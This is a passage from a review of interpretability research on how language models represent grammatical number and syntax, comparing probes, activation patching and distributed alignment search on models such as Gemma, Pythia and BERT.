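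The same head was important in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones, which switched the model's preference from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction did the reverse. The most probable words other than verbs stayed mostly the same, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a similar head, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish choice only when the subject was plural.

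This is good evidence that the Gemma models use one encoding of number for both languages, but weaker evidence about syntax. Information about the subject's number had already spread to other words in earlier layers, and the head drew on most of the sentence, not just the subject, so the experiment does not show how the model picks out the subject. It also tests only one construction, in which a relative clause follows the subject.

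### Comparing directions with CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark for testing whether the directions that probes and other methods find affect a model's output. It has 29 tasks, one of which, "The guards behind the managers are", has the same structure as the keys and the cabinet. They tested nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each direction a, of length 1, they changed the hidden state h of one sentence to match the hidden state s of its partner along a:

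h′ = h + (a · s − a · h) a

In the earlier two-number example, this turns "keys" into "key", just as reversal with α = 2 did. The new value along the direction a always comes from a real sentence, which limits the risk of pushing the hidden state too far.

They measured the effect on a logarithmic scale:

effect = log [P(rust) / P(rusts) before × P(rusts) / P(rust) after]

If "rust" is twice as probable as "rusts" before the swap and a quarter as probable after it, the effect is log(2 × 4), or about 2.1. Zero means no effect. The table gives averages over all the tasks for the largest model.

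| Source of the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) has the largest effect, as expected, because it trains the direction to change the model's output, whereas a probe learns only to predict a label. Arora and colleagues found that DAS could also make the models produce arbitrary words, "dog" for one class of sentence and "give" for the other. Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control, which can be negative. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

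The results for the smallest model show the danger that DAS will force an answer rather than find what the model normally uses. On one task with a choice between "ever" and "never", the model was right only 38% of the time, and swapping its whole hidden state had an effect of just 0.10. The DAS direction had an effect of 5.50, so much larger than the whole hidden state's that it must have forced the answer. On the task that matches the example of the keys and the cabinet, the probe's direction had an effect of 3.15 and the whole hidden state 3.28, so a linear probe had found almost everything that mattered to the choice of verb.

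An intervention at only one word and layer could easily miss information that passes through several words. In Pythia-1B, for example, information about a negative word such as "No" passed through "that", an auxiliary verb and the main verb on its way to the output.

### New constructions and new words

An intervention may work only on the sentence template the researcher used. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (April 2026), Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka tested whether different constructions share mechanisms. Seven of their constructions have a gap where a noun would normally be, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". Eight others allow words such as "any" or "ever", for example after "No" or "if". Kumon and Yanaka patched each component of Pythia and Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, and used sentences about capital cities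 to control for the distance between words.

In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads stood out for all seven gap constructions and in 20 sentences from a natural corpus, but not for the control. For "any" and "ever", the important components varied between constructions. A study of a single construction with "any" would therefore be weak evidence about the rest.

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the tests on sentences with an entirely different vocabulary. Activation patching, which involves no training, gave the same pattern. The DAS directions no longer worked well, probably because they had overfitted to the training sentences. Probe directions are also learned from training data, so they need the same check.

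Finally, they multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on gap constructions rose or stayed the same. Subject–verb agreement improved only in the sets where a phrase or clause containing another noun separates the subject from the verb, which suggests that the heads help the model relate words across intervening structure. But accuracy also rose for quantifiers and for "any" and "ever", where the researchers had found no shared mechanism, so the heads may do something more general. Amplifying randomly chosen heads by the same amount would help settle this. On HANS, an inference test designed so that syntactic shortcuts fail, amplifying the relevant heads of a Gemma 3 chat model raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, still close to guessing.

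### Predicting hidden states from grammar

A probe for parts of speech can succeed just because the hidden state identifies the word. In *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026), Gaofei Shen and colleagues used a method that can check for this. They reconstructed hidden states from linguistic features with a linear regression and measured the share of the variation in the hidden states that it left unexplained. They then removed one set of features and fitted the regression again.

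Suppose that all the features together leave 60% of the variation unexplained, and that this rises to 63% without the syntactic features and to 75% without the lexical ones. Then there are 3 percentage points of variation that only the syntactic features explain, and 15 that only the lexical features explain. These numbers are invented, but in the results for BERT, too, each set of features explained something the other did not, and the lexical features contributed more. Ordinary probes do not allow this comparison, because predicting a word vector and predicting a part of speech differ in difficulty.

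The syntactic features here are rather broad. They include each word's position, part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree, as well as the length of the sentence, so some of their contribution may come from word order. The lexical features were context-free fastText vectors, so context-dependent differences in meaning may also be credited to syntax. Removing only the dependency labels and tree depths would be a better test of whether BERT encodes trees. The method does not intervene, so in a combined study it can strengthen the probing step but cannot replace the intervention.

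### When a model represents a property

In philosophy, saying that a hidden state represents the subject's number means more than saying that the two are correlated. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions. For the hidden state of "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet", they are:

- Information. The hidden state carries information about the subject's number.
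- Use. The model uses that information to choose the verb.
- Misrepresentation. The hidden state can be wrong, for example by indicating a singular subject when the subject is "keys".

Millière matches each condition to a kind of evidence. A successful probe supports the first condition, and worse model performance after researchers remove the information supports the second. To test the third, researchers change the hidden state until the probe gives the correct answer, then check whether the model's performance improves. Both interventions require a behavioural test to measure the model's performance.

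A 2018 experiment provides evidence of the third kind. According to Geiger and colleagues, Mario Giulianelli and his co-authors used probes to preserve information about the subject's number inside an LSTM, and its subject-verb agreement improved. The relative-clause intervention likewise made BERT less likely to choose the wrong verb in sentences it had previously got wrong.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third. Harding includes the third so that representation can explain success and misrepresentation can explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation does not need to mention misrepresentation. It also prefers a general account in which representation is not relative to a task. Harding's version is more useful for planning an experiment, because any intervention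 tests whether the model uses the information on a particular task, and a corrective intervention can show whether the model's errors come from a wrong encoding or from a later step.

*Use and usability* (2026) adds the condition that information must be able to reach the part of the system that would use it, however easily an outside observer could decode it. In a left-to-right model, for example, a probe might perfectly recover the subject's number from the final layer's hidden state for "keys", but the model uses that state only to predict the word after "keys", so it cannot affect the verb. A researcher can rule out such positions before running any experiment.

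### How much evidence a claim needs

Graichen and colleagues conclude from their review that no single method is sufficient and that the strongest evidence combines observational and interventional work. Only 19% of the studies they reviewed used interventions. They are right about claims about what a model uses, but other claims need less evidence.

Behavioural tests are enough for choosing between two models on their grammar, because how a model arrives at the right verb doesn't matter for that choice. They also show whether an intervention succeeded. They are not enough to support claims about syntactic trees, because a model can produce the same verbs using a shortcut.

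Probing alone is enough if the question is only what someone could extract from a model. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. Their probe identified speakers from the hidden states of a speech model with 94.5% accuracy, which is a risk whether or not the model uses the information. Probing is also enough for an engineer who wants to build a parser on top of BERT. In both cases, the probe doesn't need to be selective and should be as powerful as possible.

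Probe results may also help researchers decide which properties to test by intervention, though the evidence for this is mixed. Belinkov cites work from 2021 in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract, as measured by description length. He also cites work from 2020 in which the features that probes recovered best were not the ones that mattered when researchers trained the model further on the same task. It is therefore reasonable to test properties with short description lengths early, without excluding a property because its description length is long.
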